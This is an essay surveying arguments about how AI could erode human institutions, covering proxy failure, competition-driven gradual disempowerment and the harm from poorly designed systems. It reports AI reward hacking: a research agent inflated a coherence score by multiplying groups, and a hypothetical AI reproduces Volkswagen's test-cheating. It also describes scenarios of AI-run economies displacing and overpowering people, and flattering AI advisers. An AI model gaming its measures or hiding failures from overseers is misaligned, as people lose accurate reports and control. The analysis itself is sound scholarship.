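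Even a small error in a proxy can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a large reward for reaching the real goal and a small one for a stepping stone towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time in a state that offers little reward, so it earns more on average by staying on the stepping stone forever. Similarly, a charity that gets a little credit for the size of its reserves might keep raising money and never spend it.

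If a proxy is within some amount ε of the true value for every possible option, the option that scores best can be at most 2ε worse than the best one available, so a small enough ε would be reassuring. But people seldom have such a guarantee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an error that looks small on the examples people have tested may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. It also warns that proxy failure does not by itself amount to a permanent catastrophe, since one would still have to explain why people could not restore what they had lost. In Christiano's scenario, the explanation has to be that the repairs fail.

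### Proxy failure in brains, evolution and organisations

John and colleagues argue that Hanoi's rat bounty is an example of a much wider pattern, which they call proxy failure. By "failure" they mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, which need not involve a breakdown. They expect pressure towards this wherever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy that can be raised without serving the goal. More complicated systems probably offer more ways to do so.

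Their example from the brain is addiction. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, acts as one of the brain's estimates of how much an action is worth. Normally it helps to strengthen useful habits. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug, while other activities seem less worthwhile. The example supports Christiano's claim that nobody has to be cheating, because the things competing for reinforcement are patterns of nerve activity, which cannot intend to cheat.

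One example from evolution is marsupials that give birth to more young than they have teats. One observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. The race to a teat seems to select healthy young, but a weaker newborn that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one. It is debatable whether this is a failure, because a newborn also has to reach a teat to survive. The organisational examples are clearer. Lincoln Electric, an American firm, paid its typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over.

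A proxy can do a great deal of harm if nothing corrects it, but often something does. John and colleagues imagine a sales department that rates its staff by how many telephone calls they make. The staff keep their calls short, revenue falls, and managers have to change the rating or risk the company's collapse. Market competition therefore limits how far a company's internal measures can drift. Natural selection similarly limits some runaway signals among animals.

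This check explains why most organisations that use bad measures survive, but it doesn't correct the top-level measure itself. Bankruptcy threatens a company whose clerks are costing it money, but not one that profits by polluting a river. John and colleagues accept that profit is itself a proxy, and they expect failures to last longest in institutions where little constrains the people who set the measures. Parliaments and courts face less of this pressure than companies do, because they rarely close when they perform badly.

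### Loopholes that nobody asked for

Laws are also imperfect statements of what people want. The security researcher Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. By that definition, much tax avoidance is hacking. Schneier argues in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) that AI systems, which have become very good at finding weaknesses in software, will also find them in tax codes, financial regulations and politics.

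This could happen because someone asks for it, for example by giving a system the world's tax codes and telling it to look for profitable loopholes. It could also happen by accident, through reward hacking by a system given an ordinary task. Schneier considers the accidental case more dangerous because people might never learn of it. If you ask a colleague to fetch you a coffee, you don't need to add that they shouldn't snatch one from a stranger. Any written goal omits countless conditions like this, which people usually understand without being told.

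Schneier's main institutional example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The cheating went unnoticed for years before it came to light in 2015. Schneier suggests that an AI system told to maximise performance while passing the test might arrive at the same design, and that the programmers would be pleased with the result.

The Volkswagen case is good evidence that software can defeat a regulator's test and that such a trick is hard to detect. It is weaker evidence for accidental hacking, because the engineers cheated deliberately. Schneier's examples of accidental hacking come mostly from simulated games and robots that had no information about human customs. A modern language model can explain why an emissions test exists, but this information protects the test only if training or instructions lead the system to act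 on it. A system that designs engines and is rewarded only for power and test results has no incentive to take clean air into account.

### Rotating, combining and overruling the measures

A bad measure can be corrected. A ministry that finds its food-safety agency neglecting its advisory work can start counting the advice it gives. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) treat such side effects as externalities, the economists' term for costs and benefits that fall on people outside a decision. They imagine a company that assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, and so loses the conversations people had there. Once the company knows this, it can include the lost collaboration in its calculation as a cost.

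Manheim describes many more ways to improve a measure. Evaluators can combine several measures, keep them secret, choose among them at random, or decide which to use after everyone has acted. They can also reward people for reaching a fixed standard instead of the highest possible number, let human judgement settle part of the result, or stop measuring altogether. Even a crude additional measure can help. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art and science don't affect it, and adding a rough measure of the time spent on art will reduce the pressure to drop art. Many businesses already hold back from rewarding what they measure. John and colleagues report that economists explain the popularity of fixed wages partly by the risk of proxy failure.

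Some of these remedies work for the imaginary agency, and others do not. If the ministry counts inspection and advice equally, staff score best by splitting their effort evenly, and true value returns to 14.1. The same happens if the ministry tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which task to count, because staff who do not know the result do best by preparing for both. Announcing that inspection will count this year and advice next year achieves nothing if staff can switch completely each January, because they would put all their effort into whichever task counts, and true value would be 10 in both years.

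Rotation works if it is quick enough. If staff can shift their effort only gradually, and the ministry changes the measure whenever the split reaches 60 to 40, true value never falls more than 0.1 below its best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that people can keep gaining from a machine with an incomplete objective if they regularly replace the objective with one that counts whatever they currently care about most. The machine must take from uncounted features only what it needs for the counted ones, must not change the world too quickly for people to respond, and must not interfere with the replacement. People must also be able to see the features that the objective leaves out.

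Every remedy has drawbacks. Extra measures do little good if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Secret measures become known as people work out what earns rewards. When rewards depend on judgement, people flatter whoever is judging them, and choosing measures at random or after the event looks unfair. Manheim notes that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than private firms, so the remedies that make gaming hardest may be the least available to the institutions in question. A tax office, for example, can hardly keep the tax rules secret, whereas a company can surprise its sales staff with a new bonus formula. Higgins, Gillett and Ross (2024) also see a tension in psychology's measurement practices between making a measure easy to read and keeping it true to its goal.

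*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a real test of combining measures. An AI research agent at a company was tuning a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups, and found that it could raise its coherence score by creating ever more groups. At the deepest levels, groups shrank to a single item, which made the hierarchy unusable. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. That gave them three criteria, and none of the agent's 15 runs met all three. The engineers concluded that the criteria really did conflict. The extra measures were still useful because they exposed a choice that the single score had hidden, but somebody then had to make that choice.

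John and colleagues use the term "proxy treadmill" for what tends to happen when a measure is repeatedly repaired. People learn to game the measure, the authority raises the standard or adds another measure, and people learn to game that too. For example, when grades go up, universities start asking about activities outside school as well. The rules become more elaborate with each round, but the measures do not always become useless. Some can still be used to tell good from bad even as everyone's numbers rise, and a few are so closely tied to the goal that nobody can fake them.

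Repair may still work, and Christiano granted that it would for a while. But he argued that someone has to choose among the remedies, and that this person's reasoning will eventually depend on reports and advice that other people and programs have optimised to please. In the food-safety example, the ministry could rotate its measures only because somebody there knew how much advice the restaurants were getting. If the ministry learned this from a survey that the agency had learned to influence, it would change the measure at the wrong time or not at all. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions can keep some people who can see the work for themselves and whose judgement does not depend on the scores.

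It also depends on speed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while organisations may take months to make a comparable change and legislation can take years. A legislature that closes tax loopholes once a year would be like the ministry that changes its measure only after the agency has moved all its staff.

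## The view that competition drives institutions away from human interests

A legislature can understand a tax loophole and still leave it open, because closing it might send companies to a country with laxer rules. Some writers put this kind of pressure at the centre of their account. They treat the market, the contest between states or the spread of ideas as the optimiser. If the result looks like the pursuit of a goal, they attribute the goal to the process as a whole, and no program, company or official has to share it.

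### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which software firms begin selling a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that hold back start to lose business, so the software spreads through almost every industry. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, strike deals so quickly that they form an economy of their own. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payments. Critch called this network of companies the production web.

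For a time people seem to gain. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which also makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because competition law in the story judges companies by what they do for consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. One could loosely describe each company as trying to maximise production, although nobody wants production for its own sake. By the time people agree that this aim conflicts with their survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Production eventually uses up or ruins things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

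Other versions of the story change who does what. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand reports on how the companies' spending benefits society, but some countries attract business with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time, as an example of what Critch called a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is another example. It hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up.

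This looks like goal-directed behaviour by James's test, because when something blocks one route to automation, automation arrives by another. Critch preferred not to call the process an agent because he thought the term would confuse more than it helped. He described competitive pressure as a control loop that removes slower ways of producing things, including people. Reforming one company would then achieve little if a rival took over its business. He therefore wanted to reduce the pressure and to build AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside.

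The story does not account for the companies' owners. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also automate and trade at full speed, but it could still pay them dividends, or buy farmland for them when food ran short. The companies in the story don't do this partly because their real objectives are opaque and left over from training that rewarded productive business practices. That is a fault in the software, which makes the story similar to the views that the problem comes from training or a bad measure.

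Competition could also drive institutions away from human interests even if their software is obedient. Suppose a company loses deals because of its board's meetings with its automated chief executive. The board might tell the software to stop consulting it, while wishing that every other company's software would keep consulting its board. The board would then have lost control even though the software followed its instructions. But this would ruin everyone only if skipping the meetings brought a large advantage and every attempt to agree on a slower pace failed.

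### Goals that belong to a collective

A group can seem to have a goal that none of its members has. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) apply Dennett's test to groups, attributing a goal to a group when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Assuming that a termite colony aims to build a mound helps greatly in predicting what it does, while assuming the same of a single termite helps little. Their AI example is a set of moderation programs on a large social network. Each program only increases engagement or filters out posts that users dislike, but together they might steadily shift users' political views. An observer would then predict the group's effects better by assuming it had a political aim than by studying the programs one at a time.

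Many harms that arise only in a group can be explained without assuming that the group has goals. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers. After each round, the model tried to answer the same ten factual questions about each article. It got about 96 per cent right at first, and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A reader might have found any single rewrite acceptable. The accumulation of small errors is enough to explain the decline, and supposing that the chain wanted to mislead people would not help predict it.

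The moderation programs are imaginary, and it is unclear whether they would pass James's stricter test by finding another way to shift opinion if the network's owners blocked the first. Hammond and colleagues called the whole subject speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI systems, although simple robots modelled on termites can build large structures without central control. They did mention bots that were meant to liven up an online forum but ended up talking to one another and crowding out the human members, which required no shared aim.

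### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that people could lose their place in this way. It starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on people. Companies need workers, so they must offer wages people will accept. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can work slowly or refuse orders. Ideas need people to believe them and pass them on, so a creed that left all its followers unable to feed themselves would not last long. Nobody designed the protection this dependence gives people, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

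AI could end institutions' dependence on human workers by doing the work more cheaply or better. A company that insisted on human managers would fall behind one that did not, and a country that insisted on human planners might fear the same. People would also have less deliberate control over institutions, because people without wages have less to spend and voters may be unable to understand laws that machines draft and apply. Where institutions already reward conduct that harms people, AI would be better than people at earning those rewards.

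On this view, institutions could drift away from human interests while keeping exactly the objectives they have now. Profit and national strength have always been imperfect proxies for what people want, but until now nobody could pursue either very far without many healthy, fairly cooperative people. The argument requires only that people stop being the best means to the ends institutions already pursue, even if AI systems don't seek influence and the proxies get no worse.

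Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures in one domain make failures in the others harder to resist. Wealth buys political influence, laws determine who can become wealthy, and culture affects what people demand from the economy and the state. A population that had lost its economic power might still protect itself through politics, unless the companies that now held the wealth were paying for the campaigns and supplying the news. They conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence their own future, perhaps permanently.

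### From a tax on wages to representation

Many governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages and social insurance contributions, which gives them a financial reason to keep people educated, healthy and employed, and to avoid provoking them. If AI systems take over people's work, wages could shrink, and this revenue with them. Governments could replace it by taxing the companies that own the AI systems, but their revenue would then depend more on those companies' success than on their citizens' success.

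Suppose a government gets 50 of every 100 units of revenue from work. A strike that stops half of all work for a month costs it 25 units of that month's revenue. If work brings in only 5 of every 100 units, the same strike costs 2.5. Citizens have the same grievance and the same right to strike in both cases, but the government has less financial reason to settle in the second.

The new taxpayers might also be few. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A government that relied on a handful of such companies for revenue, and perhaps for running its offices, would have good reason to consult them before voters.

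Elections could continue throughout. Voting gives citizens influence over their government because politicians who act against them can lose office, but as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, those in power can also restrict citizens, for instance by limiting what they may say. A government takes less risk in tightening such limits once citizens can no longer do much harm by withholding work or taxes. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, went further in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that people with no economic contribution to make would have activism as their only means of influence, and that governments that tolerated millions of full-time activists might fall behind governments that restricted civil liberties.

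Kulveit and colleagues cite states that rely on income from oil and other natural resources as evidence that governments that do not need their citizens' taxes treat them differently. The comparison is useful because such states have existed for decades, but they differ widely. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has stayed a democracy with generous public services. It is an imperfect test, though, because it was democratic before it found oil and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

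Kuwait comes closer to the conditions in the argument. Its government gets most of its revenue from oil, provides citizens with free schooling and health care, and employs most working citizens. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait shows that a state that depends little on its citizens' taxes does not necessarily neglect them. But the thesis is about citizens' influence, which they can lack even when the state looks after them.

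Pensioners are another difficulty for this chain of reasoning. They pay little tax on work and cannot threaten to strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners may also be protected by the government's reliance on workers. Most workers expect to become pensioners and have parents who already are, so they would be angry if the government took money from the old. Whether votes alone would be enough is untested, because there has not yet been a democracy in which almost nobody's work is needed.

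### Efficiency and autonomy

Competition can also weaken groups while making them richer. Richard Ngo (2026), in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, defines autonomy roughly as the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans without relying on others, even when others are hostile. He argues that economists tend to overlook its value because efficiency brings quick, measurable benefits, while autonomy helps mainly when things go badly.

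One of Ngo's examples is a tax on the value of land, which many economists admire because nobody can respond to it by producing less land. A group might own a building and run it as a community centre. Under an income tax, the group owes little if it earns little, but under a land tax it owes as much as a shop on the same site would, so it must find a steady income or leave. The land may then go to a use that earns more, but the neighbourhood loses a group that could ignore the market. Ngo thinks such groups are disproportionately important as sources of new ideas and ways of living.

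Free trade works similarly for a whole country. American companies saved money by moving manufacturing abroad, and most American military supply chains came to depend on production in China. Each purchase could make sense to the buyer while the country became easier to coerce. Ngo notes that factories had been spread more widely across the American states than finance and software are, so the decline of manufacturing also concentrated power within the country.

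AI is only one of his five cases, and he mostly leaves readers to work out how the argument applies to it. Still, his argument closely resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a population that lives on payments from automated companies may be rich but have no way to cope if the payments stop. He uses examples to identify a drawback but doesn't measure it. He acknowledges that trade also gives countries reasons not to fight. A country that gave up every efficient arrangement to keep its autonomy would be poor and perhaps easier to defeat.

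The Nobel prize-winning economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is more specific about which jobs matter politically. He distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic because they mainly processed information, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscles in the 19th century, but electrical communication made human brains more useful, and during the 20th century large organisations employed ever more people to handle information. He suggests that this growth of a literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

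AI could reverse the trend, since a program can in principle learn any job that consists of receiving and sending digital information. It would also make administration cheaper, so fewer people could direct larger organisations. Myerson warns that the resulting concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, because employers who can buy artificial intelligence have less reason to pay for human intelligence.

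He calls all such predictions informed speculation, and the link between office work and democracy is a historical conjecture, since other causes could explain the pattern. But his argument adds to the account based on tax, because the clerks and middle managers whose jobs AI threatens are often the people who can see from the inside that an institution has stopped doing its work. A minister who wants false crime figures today needs several people to compile them, and any of them might object or talk to a newspaper. Automation could remove those people long before it changed the government's revenue.

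### Could owners and voters keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), Tom Davidson raised the most detailed doubts about the thesis. He accepted that people might stop earning wages, but pointed out that they would still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If the systems did, competition among cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would not need to understand the new economy to share in it, because capable AI advisers could invest for them.

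Jan Kulveit replied that these answers shift the problem to the state. Property has value only while a state enforces the owner's rights, and redistribution works only while a state chooses to redistribute. If people live on investments and benefits, the state becomes what Kulveit calls "a more load-bearing component of the system". But the argument about tax gives reasons to expect the state to become less responsive to them at the same time.

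Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now, when property already depends on it entirely. A co-author of the original paper answered that wages limit the damage. Someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. This seems right, and it shows that Kulveit's objection is distinctive because it concerns recovery. Owners could live very well under a reliable government, but they would no longer have wages to help them recover from an unreliable one.

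The dispute about culture follows the same pattern. Davidson expected people with money to decide what AI systems produced for them, and to copy neighbours who were visibly thriving. Kulveit objected that culture forms the preferences people bring to the market. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States but are run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that made the culture. Ownership is a weak safeguard if owners make money by feeding audiences whatever holds their attention, a problem that also arises with language models trained to compete for audiences.

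Voters might step in where owners fail. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that the protection against most kinds of disempowerment will be political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but the king's connection to the authority is now in name only.

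Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay argued that British kings lost their power more through open struggle than through a slow process that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history still supports Kulveit's narrower claim that an office can keep its titles and ceremonies after losing its power, but it is a poor example of that loss happening quietly.

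Much also depends on whom a government's AI systems obey. If they serve the state as an institution, Kulveit argued, its leaders may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. If the systems serve a president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' instructions. He also asked why a system faithful to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. A constitution that bound AI systems to courts and elections as well as to ministers might avoid both outcomes, though someone would have to be able to enforce it.

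### When competition improves institutions

Competition can also make institutions better for people. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its ministers abolished serfdom and gave towns elected councils, largely to strengthen the country. Companies sometimes compete by being safer or more honest than their rivals. Critch himself noted that races to the top have historical precedents, as do races to the bottom.

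*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more generally that writers on the far future underrate economics, law and political science, and that using these disciplines tends to make bad futures look less likely. It adds that liberal institutions may still need radical changes to bring AI systems into the economic and political order.

The Prussian example can support either side. Reform strengthened Prussia because free peasants and self-governing townspeople made better producers, taxpayers and soldiers than serfs did. If machines had filled those roles, defeat might have led the ministers to buy more machines instead. Competition has spread good institutions in many places, but *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this for as long as people are useful, so the historical record cannot show what competition would do once they are no longer useful.

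Experiments with AI agents suggest that competition does not push every population in the same direction. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of language models play a game in which cooperation helped everyone but a player could gain by being selfish. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful players. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, groups of GPT-4 models began at around 70 per cent and declined, and groups of Gemini models often stayed below 60 per cent. These models are now old, and the game is far simpler than an economy. Still, the selection rule was the same for all three, so what the competitors were like at the start made a large difference.

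### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Perhaps Davidson's most important doubt was whether the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would lose power. If they had honest and capable AI advisers, they would learn that they were going to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. He therefore expected competition to concentrate power among a small elite. He guessed that everyone losing power, in a world where AI systems did what their developers wanted, was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

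A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the same discussion that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest, since someone who gives up power now may have none later. Leaders would also find it hard to agree because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating.

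Davidson tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies and states prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. Eventually nobody in charge has an adviser who will tell them that things are going wrong. He thought the argument was coherent but that things were unlikely to go that far, because companies have strong reasons to want honest answers for their own use.

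Whether a tiny elite keeps power or nobody does matters less for institutional erosion than it may seem, because a court that serves only a few hundred human owners has still failed everyone else. Davidson's objection is a good reason to doubt that competition alone would disempower every human being. It does not refute the claim that competition could make courts, parliaments and markets stop working for most people, and he found that part of the argument persuasive.

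Both sides assume that AI will go on improving until it can do most human work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises this assumption in both gradual and sudden scenarios. If some kinds of work still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power, though perhaps not enough to protect everyone else. Davidson also argued that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, so much of the work could wait. That is reasonable if people's ability to respond stays constant, but in the strike example it declines. Citizens who organised while work still supplied half the revenue could cost their government ten times as much as citizens who waited until it supplied a twentieth.

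## The view that poor design and ordinary failures explain the harm

Several writers think that talk of emergent goals distracts from ordinary causes of harm, such as faulty software and poor decisions about how to use it. For example, a tax office might send thousands of people the wrong bill because its software is faulty. One person bought the software and another decided that nobody had to check its output, and a court can ask both of them why. The error can be explained without a hidden aim, a bad target or a foreign rival. These writers disagree about much else, including whether the harm comes from AI that works badly or AI that works well.

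The choice of words can affect who gets blamed. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to how AI companies described OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. The paper warns that if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the design of its environment and management's decisions, they may help the company defend itself. The warning is sensible, but a company can be to blame even when its system does have aims of its own, just as a zoo is responsible for a tiger that escapes.

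### Damage from systems that work as designed

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI will wear institutions down even when people use it as its designers intended. Their argument covers chatbots, facial recognition and software that decides which posts to remove. They use the term "affordance" for a property of a thing that encourages some uses and discourages others. In their view, AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, accept decisions without argument and manage without one another.

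Handing skilled work to AI erodes expertise, which universities exist to produce. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay misses the practice that the essay was meant to provide. Hartzog and Silbey think an institution loses whether or not the AI is accurate. If it is right, the people using it practise less and their employers value them less. If it is wrong, the mistakes spread unless someone finds and corrects them. They cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, though this doesn't show that the workers lost skill. Their claim that AI rarely produces anything original is now outdated, but their argument about expertise doesn't depend on it, because a university would be even more tempted to delegate to a system that did produce original work.

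Hartzog and Silbey's example of a short-circuited decision comes from the rule of law. Suppose the government says you owe $100,000 in back taxes. Officials don't know exactly how their AI system reached the figure, but they assume it is unbiased and correctly calculated. Even if the figure is right, the government should still explain it, because a government that uses force owes people reasons. Without reasons, you can't contest the bill, and nobody else can tell whether the same rule would apply to them. The system also removes people who might refuse to go along. Hartzog and Silbey mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm.

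In another view, credited in a footnote to the legal scholar Ari Waldman, AI moves judgement instead of removing it. A developer now makes for all taxpayers a decision that a clerk used to make about each one. This identifies the problem more exactly, because a taxpayer can appeal against a clerk's decision but has no obvious way to appeal against a design. It also suggests that the objection applies mainly to opaque systems. Taxpayers would get better reasons from a program that applied a published rule and showed its working than they get from some tax inspectors.

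Civic life is the example of isolation. The political scientist Robert Putnam wrote about "generalized reciprocity", which means doing someone a favour, confident that somebody else will do one for you later. People learn this confidence by dealing with shopkeepers, neighbours and fellow committee members, and they get less practice if software agents do their shopping and chatbots keep them company. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that makes extra work for a colleague. Of these, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative than before, and 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy. The survey shows that careless use of AI damages trust at work, which is easier to believe than the claim that good AI would damage it too.

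On their account, the press suffers in all three ways and also from the volume of nonsense. They quote the rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. When AI makes nonsense almost effortless to produce, a newspaper that checks its facts has to compete with far more of it for attention.

None of this depends on influence-seeking, a faulty score or competition between states. Hartzog and Silbey therefore predict, unlike the other views, that a court or university would decline even if its AI were accurate and obedient and it faced no outside pressure. Their argument also implies that better alignment would not help, and that people must keep AI out of some activities altogether. They dismiss ethics principles, user consent and risk-management guardrails as half measures. They want outright bans on practices such as facial recognition surveillance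 and the bulk sale of personal data, along with electoral reform and action by schools and local governments.

These remedies fit the diagnosis poorly, because neither ban would stop a student from using a chatbot or a judge from relying on sentencing software. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this tension in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, along with the case for building tools for one institution instead of deploying general-purpose ones. A court could specify, for instance, that its research tool finds precedents and never proposes a sentence. But if such tools are safe, AI is harmful because of how people design and deploy it, which is a milder claim than the paper's title suggests.

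### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply to the claim that AI is destroying institutions. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he objects that the claim relies on an implied comparison with institutions as they ought to function. Real universities and courts often fall well short of that. For someone facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from a chatbot may be no help at all.

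Hartzog and Silbey had partly anticipated this. They concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them, but they claim that adding AI makes institutions worse. This answers the charge of nostalgia but does not address Perlman's example of the tenant. A legal system that gives her some help may be better than one that gives her none, even if its lawyers are losing skills.

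Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson would allow AI in public offices only where people remain accountable, can verify that the system works, and keep the office legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people who are short of time and money will weaken such conditions, and that resisting the temptation indefinitely would take superhuman willpower. They may be right about individuals, but organisations can make a discipline compulsory instead of relying on willpower, as airlines do when they require pilots to keep flying by hand.

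Paul Horwitz (2026), who reviewed both papers for the online law journal Jotwell, traced the disagreement to different attitudes to risk. Perlman recommends weighing the costs and benefits of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey's position makes more sense as a precaution against a loss too large and irreversible to risk. Horwitz also thought that much of the decay came before AI, which he compared to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. He pointed to the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters objected to the conduct of opinion editor James Bennet, and the publisher gave way and later fired Bennet. Horwitz argued that reporters at a healthy newspaper would have no more say over the opinion pages than the accounts department has.

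The effect of AI is hard to isolate because civic participation was already declining. Putnam dated the withdrawal from American civic life to the 1960s, so a further fall after 2022 would not by itself show that chatbots caused it. A better test would compare similar organisations that adopted AI at different times.

Two other writers dispute the scope of the claim. Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. "Current" might be more accurate, since the paper also covers systems that only classify or predict. The political scientist Kevin Munger expects the university to survive AI, though he adds in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that people may not like what it becomes. His forecast contradicts the word "destroys",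 but a university that stayed open and stopped training anyone to think would still have eroded as an institution.

### Help that uses up judgement

Vladimír Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that AI often does a task better than people would have. But he argues that people then don't exercise the ability the task requires, so the same use of AI both helps and harms. *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026) describes a ministry or court as accumulated human judgement. Its staff know which precedent governs an odd case, or which line in a budget hides a problem. They learn this over years of working beside others and write little of it down, so the institution can lose it in a single round of budget cuts.

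He expects the loss to begin with a real productivity gain. In a British government trial, an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each, roughly a seventeenth of a working day. At that rate, a team of seventeen could do the same work with one person fewer. The easiest person to do without is a junior, whose output AI can most easily match, but juniors would have become the next generation of experienced staff.

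Almost every measure that an institution applies to itself counts output, which AI sustains, so managers see nothing wrong. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 rulings a year for an agency and makes 20 mistakes. Experienced staff catch 18, and two bad rulings get through. Ten years later, the agency still reports 1,000 rulings a year, but its staff have never drafted one and catch only six of the 20 mistakes, so 14 bad rulings get through.

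On the same numbers, if the system had meanwhile improved and made only two mistakes a year, the public would be no worse off even if the staff caught neither. Šucha considers AI safe for screening sources or making forecasts that people check against events each day. He does not consider it safe for drafting the options in a minister's brief, where the wording affects which policies seem possible and no later event shows that another wording would have been better. In such work, nobody can know whether the system makes twenty mistakes or two unless some people still have the judgement to recognise them.

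Economists have reached similar conclusions. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, by neosimbionte, describes a February 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that models how AI agents can improve today's decisions while weakening people's incentives to maintain collective knowledge in the long run. The result depends on the model's assumptions. Rodrik (2026), in *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us*, considers the displacement of human thought a greater risk than job losses, partly because AI models rely on the knowledge that people produce.

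Unlike Hartzog and Silbey, Šucha thinks that using less AI is neither possible nor desirable. He proposes that institutions periodically test what their staff can do without AI, and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance in a "dependency index". They would also separate tasks that AI may take over from judgement that it must not replace. He criticises the EU's AI Act for assessing systems one at a time, because he argues that the harm comes from the combined effect of dozens of unremarkable systems. Pollution regulators faced a similar problem and learned to measure total emissions rather than each chimney's.

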